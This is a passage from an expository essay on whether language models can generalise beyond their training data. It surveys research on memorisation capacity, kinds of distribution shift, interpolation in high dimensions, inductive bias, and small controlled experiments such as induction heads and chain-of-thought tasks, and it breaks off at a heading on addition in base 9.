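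These results show that models can store long passages, but not what proportion of a typical training set they store. A model may have stored a passage even if researchers fail to extract it, so the confirmed cases are a minimum. Some estimates may be too high because, as Luo and colleagues note, a prompt can contain hints that help a model produce the right text without having memorised it.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

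The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does learning require memorization?* (2020) that accurate prediction requires some memorisation when the data has a long tail. In such data, many kinds of case are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the data.

Suppose a source produces questions about 100,000 obscure composers, such as where each was born. Each composer is the subject of one question in a million, so together they make up 10% of all questions. In a training set of a million questions, about 37% of these composers will not appear, another 37% will appear exactly once, and the rest will appear more often. Where a particular composer was born can't be worked out from information about the others.

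A learner that does not store examples it has seen only once cannot answer questions about the composers who appeared exactly once. These composers account for about 3.7% of fresh questions, which a learner that memorised the single examples could answer. Memorisation therefore lowers the expected error here, whereas overfitting raises it.

Some examples that appear only once will be errors or oddities that never come up again. The learner cannot tell these apart from useful rare facts, because it has seen each only once. Storing an oddity does little harm, while discarding a useful fact causes a mistake whenever someone asks about it, so the better policy is to store both.

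The argument holds only if rare cases make up a large enough share of the data, their answers cannot be worked out from other cases, and memorising unusual cases does not affect the answers to ordinary questions. The image classifiers trained on partly random labels did not meet the last condition, since their predictions on new pictures became worse. The argument justifies memorising where an obscure composer was born, but not the exact wording of the page that gives the birthplace.

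### How much a model has room to store

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorise by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information. As with random labels, any improvement over guessing had to come from memorisation. As they added strings, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. The average was 3.51 when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers.

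They also mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. Applying the estimate to that model gives:

8 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

In the example from Finzi and colleagues, the typical loss is 2, which equals about 2.9 bits per token. A model that can already predict language in general would need roughly this much extra capacity per token to store a text exactly. Even if the model used all its capacity for this, it could store only about 10 billion tokens, or 0.07% of its training text, so it cannot have stored most of that text word for word.

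The capacity estimate comes from models with at most 20 million weights, and other methods give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight when small models memorised random labels. The conclusion holds whichever figure is right, because even if every weight held a full 32 bits of text, the 8-billion-weight model could store only 0.017 bits per training token.

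A model's limited capacity also favours patterns over isolated facts, because one pattern helps to predict many passages. Lotfi and colleagues tested this by compressing models more and more heavily. The models lost their ability to recall memorised facts faster than their ability to recognise structured patterns.

The figure of 0.002 bits is an average, so we cannot use it to tell whether a model has stored a particular passage. Ten billion tokens is a tiny part of the training text, but it equals 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A model is especially likely to store repeated text. A 1,000-token passage that appears 10,000 times makes up 10 million tokens of the training data, and the model lowers its loss on all of them by storing the passage once. Doing so would take about 2,900 bits, or the capacity of roughly 800 of its 8 billion weights.

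## What counts as outside the training distribution

A language model can store only a small fraction of its training text, so it must answer many questions by methods other than recall. According to the confinement premise, these methods fail outside the training distribution. Testing this premise requires a definition of "outside", and researchers use several.

### Five kinds of shift

Suppose that each example has an input x, such as a product review, and an answer y, such as whether the reviewer liked the product. The probability of the pair is:

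p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) is how often an input occurs, and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is for that input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies over 400 papers partly by which of these probabilities changes between training and testing. Researchers also describe shifts by how the new inputs differ from the old ones, as in the last three rows of this table.

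| Kind of shift | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input frequencies | 1% of questions are about law | 50% of questions are about law |
| Changed relation between input and answer | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software | "It doesn't run" is praise for mascara |
| Inputs outside the support | Stories without spelling mistakes | Stories with spelling mistakes |
| New combinations of known parts | "Black" and "cat", but never "black cat" | "Black cat" |
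| Greater length | Sentences of up to 20 words to translate | Sentences of 60 words to translate |

Papers use different names for these changes. A change in how often different inputs occur is usually called "covariate shift". Many researchers call a change in the relation between inputs and answers "concept shift". Hupkes and colleagues call it "label shift", but *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses that name for a change in how often each answer occurs.

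More context can often resolve a changed relation. Hupkes and colleagues point out that if the input states that the review is about mascara, the same words no longer need two contradictory answers. This doesn't help when the world has changed. After an election, "The prime minister is" may need a new name, which the model can't have learned in training if the election came after its last training text.

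New combinations and greater length can still be within the training distribution. A source of ordinary English produces "black cat" fairly often, so if a small training sample happens to lack the phrase, a model that handles it has only generalised within the distribution. But if researchers delete every "black cat" from the source before training, the phrase is outside the distribution.

### Density and support

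A shift in density makes some inputs more common and others rarer, but the training source could have produced all of them. A shift in support introduces inputs that the source could not have produced.

A shift in density can still make a model much less accurate. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) describes training data in which 90% of cats appear indoors and 90% of dogs appear outdoors. A classifier that relied only on the setting would be right 90% of the time. If the proportions were reversed in new photographs, it would be right only 10% of the time, even though the training data included both animals in both settings.

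Researchers who know how the frequencies will change can correct for this by weighting each training example by its new probability divided by its old one. If questions about law rise from 1% to 50%, each legal example counts 50 times as much. But if the training source never produces legal questions, the formula divides by zero and there are no examples to reweight. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that a distribution does not determine any relation between input and answer outside its support, so every possible relation there is equally compatible with it.

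For text, the strict definition of support is almost too broad to be useful. People post spelling mistakes, random keystrokes and nonsense, so nearly any short string has some tiny chance of appearing on the web. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead ask whether the input could *reasonably* have come from the training source. This test is more practical, but it relies on judgement rather than a sharp boundary.

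What counts as out-of-distribution also depends on the model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses spelling mistakes as a clear case, studying a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain almost no mistakes. A misspelled story is therefore out-of-distribution for that model, but it would be ordinary input for a model trained on the web.

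### Interpolation in many dimensions

Whether a model "only interpolates" depends on what counts as lying between the training examples. A common definition uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when its input falls inside the hull and extrapolates when its input falls outside.

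Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition interpolation almost never happens with realistic data. A picture with 100 pixels is a point with 100 coordinates, and in that many dimensions new points nearly always fall outside the hull.

This is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The outer 1% of the radius accounts for 2% of the area of a disc, but 63% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. A new random point is therefore likely to be near the surface. Averages of training points lie closer to the centre, because random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles to one another. The average of two random points near the surface lies about 0.71 of the way out from the centre, and the average of ten about 0.32. The hull can contain the new point only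 if some training point lies in almost the same direction, and the number of points needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem that makes this precise for points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to zero unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200.

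The researchers found the same pattern in real photographs, each described by a trained image network with 512 numbers. Using only 10 of those numbers, they found that 90% of test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

In many dimensions, nearly every new case lies beyond the training data in some direction, yet image classifiers get most new pictures right. This undermines the idea of a language model as a curve that veers off past its last data point. Text can be an even more extreme case. A standard way to turn tokens into numbers gives each token a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position. No text is then an average of other texts of the same length. If interpolation covers only averages of training texts, a model extrapolates whenever its input is not a word-for-word copy of a training text,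 so any model that can handle a new sentence does more than interpolate.

### Distance in the learned space

One objection is that raw pixels and tokens are the wrong space to measure in. The same input can be interpolation in one space and extrapolation in another. Suppose a learner has seen the hour hand of a clock at each of the twelve hours and must now deal with half past twelve. The hand's new angle is 15 degrees, halfway between 0 and 30, so this is interpolation if we measure angles. But the tip of the hand lies just outside the twelve-sided figure that joins its earlier positions, so it is extrapolation if we measure points on the clock face.

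Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this reply on small networks that classify digits and pictures. Each network's last layer before the decision held 128 numbers. A second network compressed these into a shorter list and reconstructed them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy. In those compressed spaces, nearly all the test pictures fell inside the hull.

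When each picture was represented by 16 numbers, only about half of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, so those inside could be compared with those outside. Distance to the nearest training picture predicted whether the network would classify a new picture correctly much more reliably than whether the picture was inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks do interpolate, in the sense that they succeed close to known examples.

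Compression can also create the appearance of interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and applied eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions. All eight drawings lost the information about which points lay outside. Bonnasse-Gahot's method has a safeguard against this, which the drawings lack, because the compressed numbers had to preserve the network's accuracy. Neither study tested a language model.

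If the relevant space is the learned one, the claim that a model "only interpolates" may be true, but it limits the model much less than it seems to. Learning a space in which new problems lie close to old ones can be most of what solving them requires. A falling apple and the orbiting Moon seem unrelated until someone describes both by mass and distance and finds that they follow the same law. Anyone who says that a model only interpolates therefore has to specify the representation, and how different two problems can look while still being close together in it.

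### Equal loss, different behaviour elsewhere

A low test loss does not determine how a model behaves outside its training distribution. The expected loss is an average over texts from that distribution, so a context with zero probability does not affect it. Two models could continue such a context in completely different ways and still have the same expected loss.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues demonstrated this in *Position* (2024) with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts that broke the order rule and counted how often it still made the numbers match. For example, it could complete abaa as abaabb.

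| Training | Test loss | Completions with matching numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With extra rule-breaking prompts, completed so that the numbers did not match | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra rule-breaking prompts, completed so that the numbers matched | 0.0199 | 83% |

The extreme results come from models that the researchers deliberately pushed in opposite directions, so these results don't show how much models vary in practice. But even with ordinary training, 20 runs from different random starting points ranged from 34% to 63%.

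Real text rarely gives a context a probability of exactly zero, but very rare contexts cause nearly the same problem. Suppose that one token in a billion is the answer to a certain kind of question, and that two models differ only in the probability they give the right answers, which is 0.9 for one and 0.001 for the other. Their expected losses differ by about seven billionths, far too little for an ordinary test set to detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result in an idealised setting, showing that for any model capable of in-context learning, there is another with almost the same loss that lacks this ability.

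### Hume's problem and the no-free-lunch theorem

This is a modern form of an old philosophical problem. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies the expectation that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot justify it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because arguing that the expectation will keep working since it has worked so far already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

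A learner of English that hears only simple pairs such as "The dog can bark" and "Can the dog bark?" could infer that questions are formed by moving the first auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "will", to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question for any sentence with only one auxiliary, but they give different questions for "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", while moving the main one gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?" More simple pairs would not help the learner choose the correct rule, because both rules fit all of them.

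The no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996, formalises this. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and must answer ten more. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers to the new questions, all consistent with what the learner has seen. For each question, the answer is yes in half of these sets and no in the other half. If all 1,024 sets are equally likely, every learner will get five right on average, whether it uses a sophisticated method or tosses a coin.

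The theorem shows that a learner can do better than guessing on new questions only by favouring some patterns over others, and that it succeeds when the patterns it favours match those in the world. Learning is still possible because the theorem's condition that every set of answers is equally likely describes the world poorly. Most possible sets of answers have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible sets of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions could be stored in fewer than 990 bits. Real questions tend to have much more regular answers.

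These preferences are the learner's inductive bias, and every learner, human or machine, needs them to go beyond its data. People get their biases from evolution and earlier experience, while a network gets them from its design, starting weights and training procedure. Since neither kind of learner's data determines the right answer elsewhere, this limit does not show that models are confined in a way that people are not. Whether they are depends on how well each learner's biases suit the task.

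### How a bias fills the gap

One bias comes from the ReLU, a component of many networks that makes their output a set of connected straight pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that simple networks of this kind continue in a straight line far from their training data. These networks can therefore extend a straight relation correctly but fail on most curved ones, as the line fitted to part of the sine curve did.

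Rocha and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes the same structure that generated the data. This is plausible if "generalises" means being exactly right at any distance from the data, but an approximation can remain useful for some way beyond it. The cubic that was badly wrong about the sine curve at x = 3 is within 0.01 of it at x = 1, which is twice as far out as the training data went.

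Starting weights are another source of bias. Suppose that a classifier scores a restaurant review by adding up a weight for each word, and that "soggy" never occurs in its training reviews. Changing the weight for "soggy" would not affect the loss on any of them, so training leaves it unchanged. If the weight started at a random value, the classifier's response to "soggy" is random too, but if it came from pretraining on other text, where the word appears in complaints, the response may well be right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for this type of classifier, the training data determines behaviour on the kinds of variation it contains, and the starting weights determine how that behaviour extends beyond them.

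Their experiments with image networks fit this account. Pretrained networks did much better than networks trained from scratch on upside-down pictures, even though none of the training pictures had been upside down. But pretraining barely helped with a change in density, where a tint that had been associated with particular classes in training no longer was. So pretraining may help a model handle inputs outside its later training data without correcting a misleading pattern inside that data.

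A preference for simple rules is a third kind of bias. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, propose that a rational learner should extend the simplest theory that fits its data. They found signs of this preference in a transformer trained on the strings of a's and b's, which learned the easier rule before the whole pattern. But which rules are easy to learn seems to depend on the network. Across six artificial languages, no single network design was best at extending the rules. Transformers did well on most of the languages but struggled where they had to track whether the number of a's was even.

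### Questions for a model trained on the web

In these small experiments, the researchers knew exactly what the training source could produce. For a commercial language model, nobody can say how far a given question lies from the nearest training example.

Part of the problem is that some developers keep their training data secret. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume training and test data differ without checking. Sometimes the researchers could not check. For instance, some tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection, were designed to measure generalisation, but the developers of the models tested on it had not released their training data.

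Publishing the data would not fully solve the problem. A search can find exact copies of a question among trillions of tokens, but the closest training example might be a paraphrase, a translation, or a problem about trains that can be solved the same way as one about water tanks. Whether these examples count as close to the question depends on how distance is measured, and the measure that matters most may be the one the model has learned.

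What counts as outside the training distribution also depends partly on how the training source is described. Developers have a particular collection of text, and the distribution it came from is an idealisation. The same collection can be described as "web pages up to 2025", which excludes a legal judgment from 2026, or as "English legal writing", which includes it.

The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, suggests treating "out-of-distribution" as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no property. This fits the evidence that accuracy falls with distance from the training data, but it requires a scale for that distance. Researchers who control all of a model's training text can set one, for example by removing a combination of words or every sentence above a certain length. For models trained on the web, they can at least name the difference they are testing before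 they see the result. Then nobody can later reclassify a solved problem as familiar or a failed one as too remote.

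## Experiments on models whose training data is fully known

The cleanest tests of the confinement premise use models trained on data that the researchers generated themselves. But the tasks are artificial, and most of the models are tiny compared with commercial ones.

### Adding a line to a wave

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers with 9.5 million weights, each on about a billion sequences of numbers. Each sequence paired inputs to a hidden function with their outputs, and the model had to predict the output for the next input. The function changed with every sequence, so the model had to identify it from the examples in the prompt, which is a form of in-context learning.

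In one run, half of the training functions were straight lines and half were waves. The model predicted new lines and new waves well, and learning both families barely reduced its accuracy. In a related test, a model trained on two kinds of linear function had about the same squared error on each as a model trained on that kind alone. But a model trained on only one kind did poorly on the other.

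The researchers then gave examples from weighted sums of a line and a wave to the line-and-wave model. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated the sum, but erratic when both parts contributed substantially. The model also failed on very slow and very fast waves, with frequencies below 0.01 or above 5, although it handled moderately rare frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training functions had frequencies that extreme.

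Every training sequence came from a pure line or a pure wave, so nothing in the data showed that functions can be added together. The training loss therefore didn't constrain how the model handled sums. A person might try adding a line and a wave because, unlike the model, they have seen combined effects elsewhere, such as temperatures that rise over decades while swinging with the seasons.

### Repeating a learned step

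Language models often do better on hard problems when they use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested how well this ability transfers, using two operations on strings of letters. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so LAMP becomes YNZC. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so LAMP becomes AMPL. Each problem named two operations to apply in turn, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

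The models were right every time on pairs of operations that were in the training data. The table shows how often they were exactly right on pairs that were not in the training data.

| Pairs in the training data | Pair tested | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–shift, shift–replace, shift–shift | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–replace, replace–shift, shift–replace | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
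| Replace–shift | Shift–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–replace | Replace–shift | 0% | 100% |

Replacing twice should turn LAMP into YNZC and then back into LAMP. The models got YNZC right but then applied a shift, as they had in training, and answered NZCY. Their few correct answers were coincidences, on strings where a shift gives the same result as a second replacement. For example, both operations turn ANAN into NANA and NANA back into ANAN. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property. That is 0.006%, which matches the models' score after rounding.

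The perfect answers in the last two rows are misleading too. Replacing and shifting give the same result in either order, so a model that applied them in the order from its training data instead of the instructed order would write the wrong intermediate string but still reach the right answer. If the researchers had marked only the answers, they would have recorded perfect generalisation. When they introduced a third operation, for which order matters, models trained on one order got no answers right in the other.

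These results show that the models had not learned to follow each instruction independently, but little in the training data required them to. In the run that ended with the replace–replace test, "shift" always came second when "replace" came first, so a model could ignore the second instruction in those problems without making a training error. The models quickly learned to handle the missing pair once it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that success depends on similar patterns in the training data. The result is equally consistent with the models having learned both operations and lacking only evidence that one could be applied twice in a row.

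Zhao and colleagues found the same trends in models they trained with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and in two general-purpose language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, that they fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Small size therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures, at least up to 14 billion weights, but narrow training might. Even a large model fine-tuned on a handful of patterns has only those patterns as evidence of what the new instructions mean.

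The researchers also corrupted the test problems by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. At a noise level of 30%, the accuracy of both fine-tuned models fell from 100% to nearly zero. Some of that loss may have been unavoidable, because deleting a letter from LAMP removes information that the answer depends on. Consistent with this, noise in the strings and operation names did more harm than noise in the surrounding words.

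Zhao and colleagues describe chain-of-thought reasoning as a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and offer a theorem in support:

expected error on the test source ≤ training error + 2B × D + sampling error

B is the largest possible loss. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if their supports do not overlap. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so a high bound does not mean that the model will fail. When the supports do not overlap, the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, and even a model that made no errors would satisfy it.

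### Longer problems

Models failed even more sharply on unfamiliar lengths. Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of two to six letters. Accuracy was 100% at four letters and zero at every other length. The models tended to add or drop letters until their working was the same length as in the training examples. Padding the training examples with blank tokens did not help, but joining several examples and cutting the result into segments did. The researchers explain that this exposed the models to a range of lengths.

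Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained models to find the shortest path between two points on a map, then tested them separately on new maps and on longer paths. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those in training, which the researchers attribute to "recursive instability". Extra computation at test time improved performance but did not fix the failure on longer paths. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, made training more stable but did not extend the limits set by the training data.

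Longer problems are harder for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 10-step solution succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step solution about 37% of the time. So a falling score on longer problems doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the general method. But accumulated mistakes can't explain a fall from 100% to zero after adding one letter, so those models had learned something specific to four-letter strings.

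### Programs with unfamiliar structures

In other experiments, models partly succeeded. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, generated every valid arithmetic program with up to six operations, such as adding, dividing or taking a sine. After removing duplicates and programs that gave no usable output, they had about 7 million. They trained small transformers to write a program from 1,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. A generated program counted as correct only if it gave the right output for all 1,000 inputs.

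The researchers placed every program on two maps. One map grouped programs by behaviour (the shape of the graph they produce) and the other by structure (how their operations are nested). For each map, they drew a boundary around the central 80% of programs, trained a model on programs inside the boundary, and tested the model on unseen programs from inside and outside it.

| Map used to draw the boundary | Solved at the first try, inside | Solved at the first try, outside |
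|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

Unfamiliar behaviour did not measurably lower the success rate, but unfamiliar structure lowered it by nearly a third. With ten tries per problem, the rate still fell from 41.6% to 30.5%. In unfamiliar regions, the programs that models solved tended to be closer to a training example than those they failed on. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models work by "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", interpolating between known programs instead of composing new ones from first principles.

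The scores do not fully support that conclusion. A model confined to the structures in its training data would score zero outside the boundary, but this one solved 13% of the problems on its first try. Part of the drop could also come from difficulty rather than novelty, if programs far from the centre are harder to write even for a model trained on them. Training a second model on the outer programs would separate the two explanations. The models also had to write each program without working through intermediate steps first.

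### Keeping one rule when another is broken

Some models do much better than chance on prompts that their training source could never have produced. The previous section described transformers trained on strings of a's followed by equally many b's. When a prompt broke the order rule, they often still completed the string with equal numbers of each letter. Mészáros and colleagues ran this kind of test on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. They compared transformers with several other designs, including the LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory. Each prompt broke one rule, and the score was the share of completed strings that obeyed the other.

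| Strings in the training data | Rule that could still be kept | Chance | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 66% | 38% |
| a's, b's and c's in order, equally many of each | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 19% | 7% |
| Round and square brackets, correctly nested | Square brackets nested | 13% | 98% | 54% |
| Round and square brackets, paired but not always nested | Square brackets paired | 13% | 98% | 100% |
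| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 7% | 100% |
| A b, then any mix with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 45% | 86% |

In the bracket tests, the prompt began with a closing round bracket, which no training string could do. The transformer still handled the square brackets correctly 98% of the time. The scores are somewhat inflated because Mészáros and colleagues reported each model's highest accuracy and counted only the strings it finished, but this matters little when chance accuracy is 13%.

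The transformer's poor results with even numbers are weak evidence about extrapolation. Its accuracy was also below chance on ordinary prompts from the same languages, at 16% and 39%, so it had not reliably learned the rule. Its test loss was nearly the same as the LSTM's, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

People can also fail to extend a rule in this way. In a small pilot study, Mészáros and colleagues showed people three example strings of a's and b's and asked them to complete prompts that broke the order rule. The participants kept the numbers of a's and b's equal less often than the transformer did. The study was too small to support a general comparison, and the researchers present it only as a rough guide.

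### How an induction head copies a new pattern

Researchers have worked out how transformers perform one simple kind of generalisation. Suppose a story introduces a character with the invented name Zorvik Pellam and later mentions "Zorvik". A language model can predict that "Pellam" comes next even if its training text never contained the name. For simplicity, this example assumes that "Zorvik" and "Pellam" are each a single token.

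Transformers contain attention heads, which let each position in a text collect information from earlier positions. Two heads in different layers can complete the name together:

1. A previous-token head passes information from each position to the next one. The position of "Pellam" then also carries a record that "Zorvik" came just before it.
2. When "Zorvik" appears again, an induction head compares it with the records at earlier positions and finds the match at "Pellam".
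3. The induction head copies the token at that position into the prediction, which makes "Pellam" the most likely next word.

The mathematics shows why the particular word doesn't matter. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Leaving aside information about position, the induction head's attention to an earlier position depends on this score:

score = e(current token) · M · e(token just before that position)

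Here e(token) is the token's vector, and M is a matrix that combines the weights of the two heads. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, found that training brings M close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which scales every vector by the same amount without turning it. The score then measures how similar the two vectors are, so it is usually highest when the tokens are the same, whichever token it is. The heads can therefore complete a repeated phrase even if its tokens never appeared in a repeated phrase during training.

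Song and colleagues watched this mechanism develop in a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained it on random sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice and some tokens were much more common than others. In the test data, the repeated segment was 25 tokens long and all tokens were equally common.

At first the model learned only which tokens were common, which did not help on the test sequences. After about 2,000 training steps, the two layers abruptly became aligned and the error fell on both kinds of sequence. The final error was lower on the unfamiliar sequences, because a longer repeat gives the model more information. A model with one layer never learned more than token frequencies.

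Both kinds of sequence used the same 64 tokens, so the experiment tested new frequencies and greater length, but not new tokens. It does show how a model can succeed by combining simple operations. One head learned to pass on information about the preceding token, and the other learned to match tokens. Neither operation depends on a particular phrase, so together the heads can handle combinations absent from the training data.

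### Variety in the training data

When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool, the size of the pool determined whether the same two-layer model learned to copy. With 1,000 different segments the model learned the general rule, and with 750 it took longer. With fewer than about 740 it did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, and when the pool was small it memorised the segments instead.

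In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied the effect of variety more broadly. Each problem gave one complete example of a pattern, followed by the first two tokens of another for the model to finish. In an ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. So "fox oak fox, hen elm" continues with "hen", while "fox oak oak, hen elm" continues with "elm".

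In some runs, half of the tokens appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. Suppose animals were always A and trees were always B. A model could then use a shortcut, answering with the fourth word if the third is an animal and with the fifth if the third is a tree. Li and Webb tested for this by reversing the roles. The correct continuation of "oak fox oak, elm hen" is "elm", but the shortcut gives "hen".

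Models trained on these fixed roles with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on ordinary problems but failed when the roles were reversed. Models with larger vocabularies passed both tests, likely because learning each token's role separately takes more work as the vocabulary grows, while comparing the third token with the first two does not.

Li and Webb also replaced the models' internal signal for one pattern at the third token with the signal for the other, and counted how often the answer switched to match. Frequent switching suggests that the model represents the pattern separately from the words that fill it. In models trained without fixed roles, the switching rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 tokens from 5% to 95%. Even with few tokens and only two patterns, the rate eventually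 rose sharply if training continued long after the models had become accurate, much as in grokking.

The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might have favoured abstract rules, and the switching rate stayed at about 90% or higher. A plain network without attention reached 100%, although it took about twice as many training steps to become accurate.

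Variety helped with the arithmetic programs too. Voigt and colleagues compared three training sets of a million programs each that differed only in which programs they contained. The table gives the share of problems solved on the first try.

| Training programs chosen for | Tested on varied behaviour | Tested on varied structure | Tested on both kinds of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied behaviour | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
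| Varied structure | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Both kinds of variety | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

Voigt and colleagues summarise this as a rise in success outside the training distribution from about 10% to about 19%. The 10% figure comes from the model trained for varied behaviour, which was the weakest outside its own distribution. The improvement over the model trained for varied structure was smaller. On varied behaviour, the model trained on both kinds of variety scored below the 30.5% reached by the model trained for varied behaviour alone.

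Variety may help for two reasons, which have different implications for the confinement premise. A varied training set makes it more likely that a test problem is close to a training example. Voigt and colleagues explain their result this way, and on that account variety brings the test closer to the training data without helping the model generalise further from it. This can't explain the reversed-role results, because no token in those runs had ever appeared in its new role, however large the vocabulary was. There, variety seems to have made a shortcut harder to learn than the rule, and the rule also worked outside the training distribution.

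How much the training data varies predicts success less well than whether it varies in the same respect as the test. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on many thousands of different four-letter strings, but this did not prepare them for five-letter strings. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model was trained on about a billion functions but no sums of functions. Larger vocabularies are an encouraging exception, since adding more tokens with fixed roles prepared models for a reversal that none of those tokens had undergone.

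### From small models to large ones

Successes in these experiments have broader implications than failures. A small model that succeeds outside its training distribution disproves the general claim that a model fitted to data cannot do so, whereas a failure shows only that this kind of network fails after this kind of training. Web text contains strings of many lengths and many descriptions of trends with cycles added to them, so a large language model trained on it may not share the failures in this section, though it may have other gaps that nobody has identified.

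Size alone doesn't seem to close such gaps. Voigt and colleagues found that each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. The penalty for unfamiliar structures grew slightly with scale. But their largest model had only eight layers, so applying this trend to commercial models would be a long extrapolation.

It is also uncertain whether results on numbers carry over to language. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment with tokens instead of raw numbers, but the model barely learned the task. Li and Webb's transformers inferred the pattern from an example in a similar way to the large language models studied in earlier work, but applied it to new tokens by a different method.

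Induction heads provide the strongest link between small and large models. Song and colleagues identified these heads in language models with up to 70 billion weights and measured the effect of switching them off. Llama 2 70B normally solved 59% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 1% without its 250 strongest induction heads, but 50% without 250 random heads. The accuracy of the newer Llama 3 70B fell from 89% to 51% without the induction heads and to 87% without random heads. Song and colleagues suggest that the models need to copy intermediate results from one line of working to the next.

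In simpler tasks, the effect of switching off induction heads depended on how familiar the prompt was. In one task, models had to sort things into sports, plants and animals, using examples in the prompt. Switching off 50 induction heads made little difference when the prompt used the ordinary category names, but substantially reduced accuracy when it used arbitrary symbols instead. Song and colleagues suggest that the models can rely on memorised associations for familiar prompts, but need to combine these with copying when the labels are new.

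## Familiar tasks altered to defeat recall

Outside researchers can't remove a task from a commercial model's training data, as they can with small models they train themselves, but they can alter the task. They choose a task the model does well and change whatever it could have recalled, keeping the logic and difficulty as close to the original as possible. The model should do about as well as before if it has a general procedure, and much worse if it depends on recall.

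### Addition in base 9

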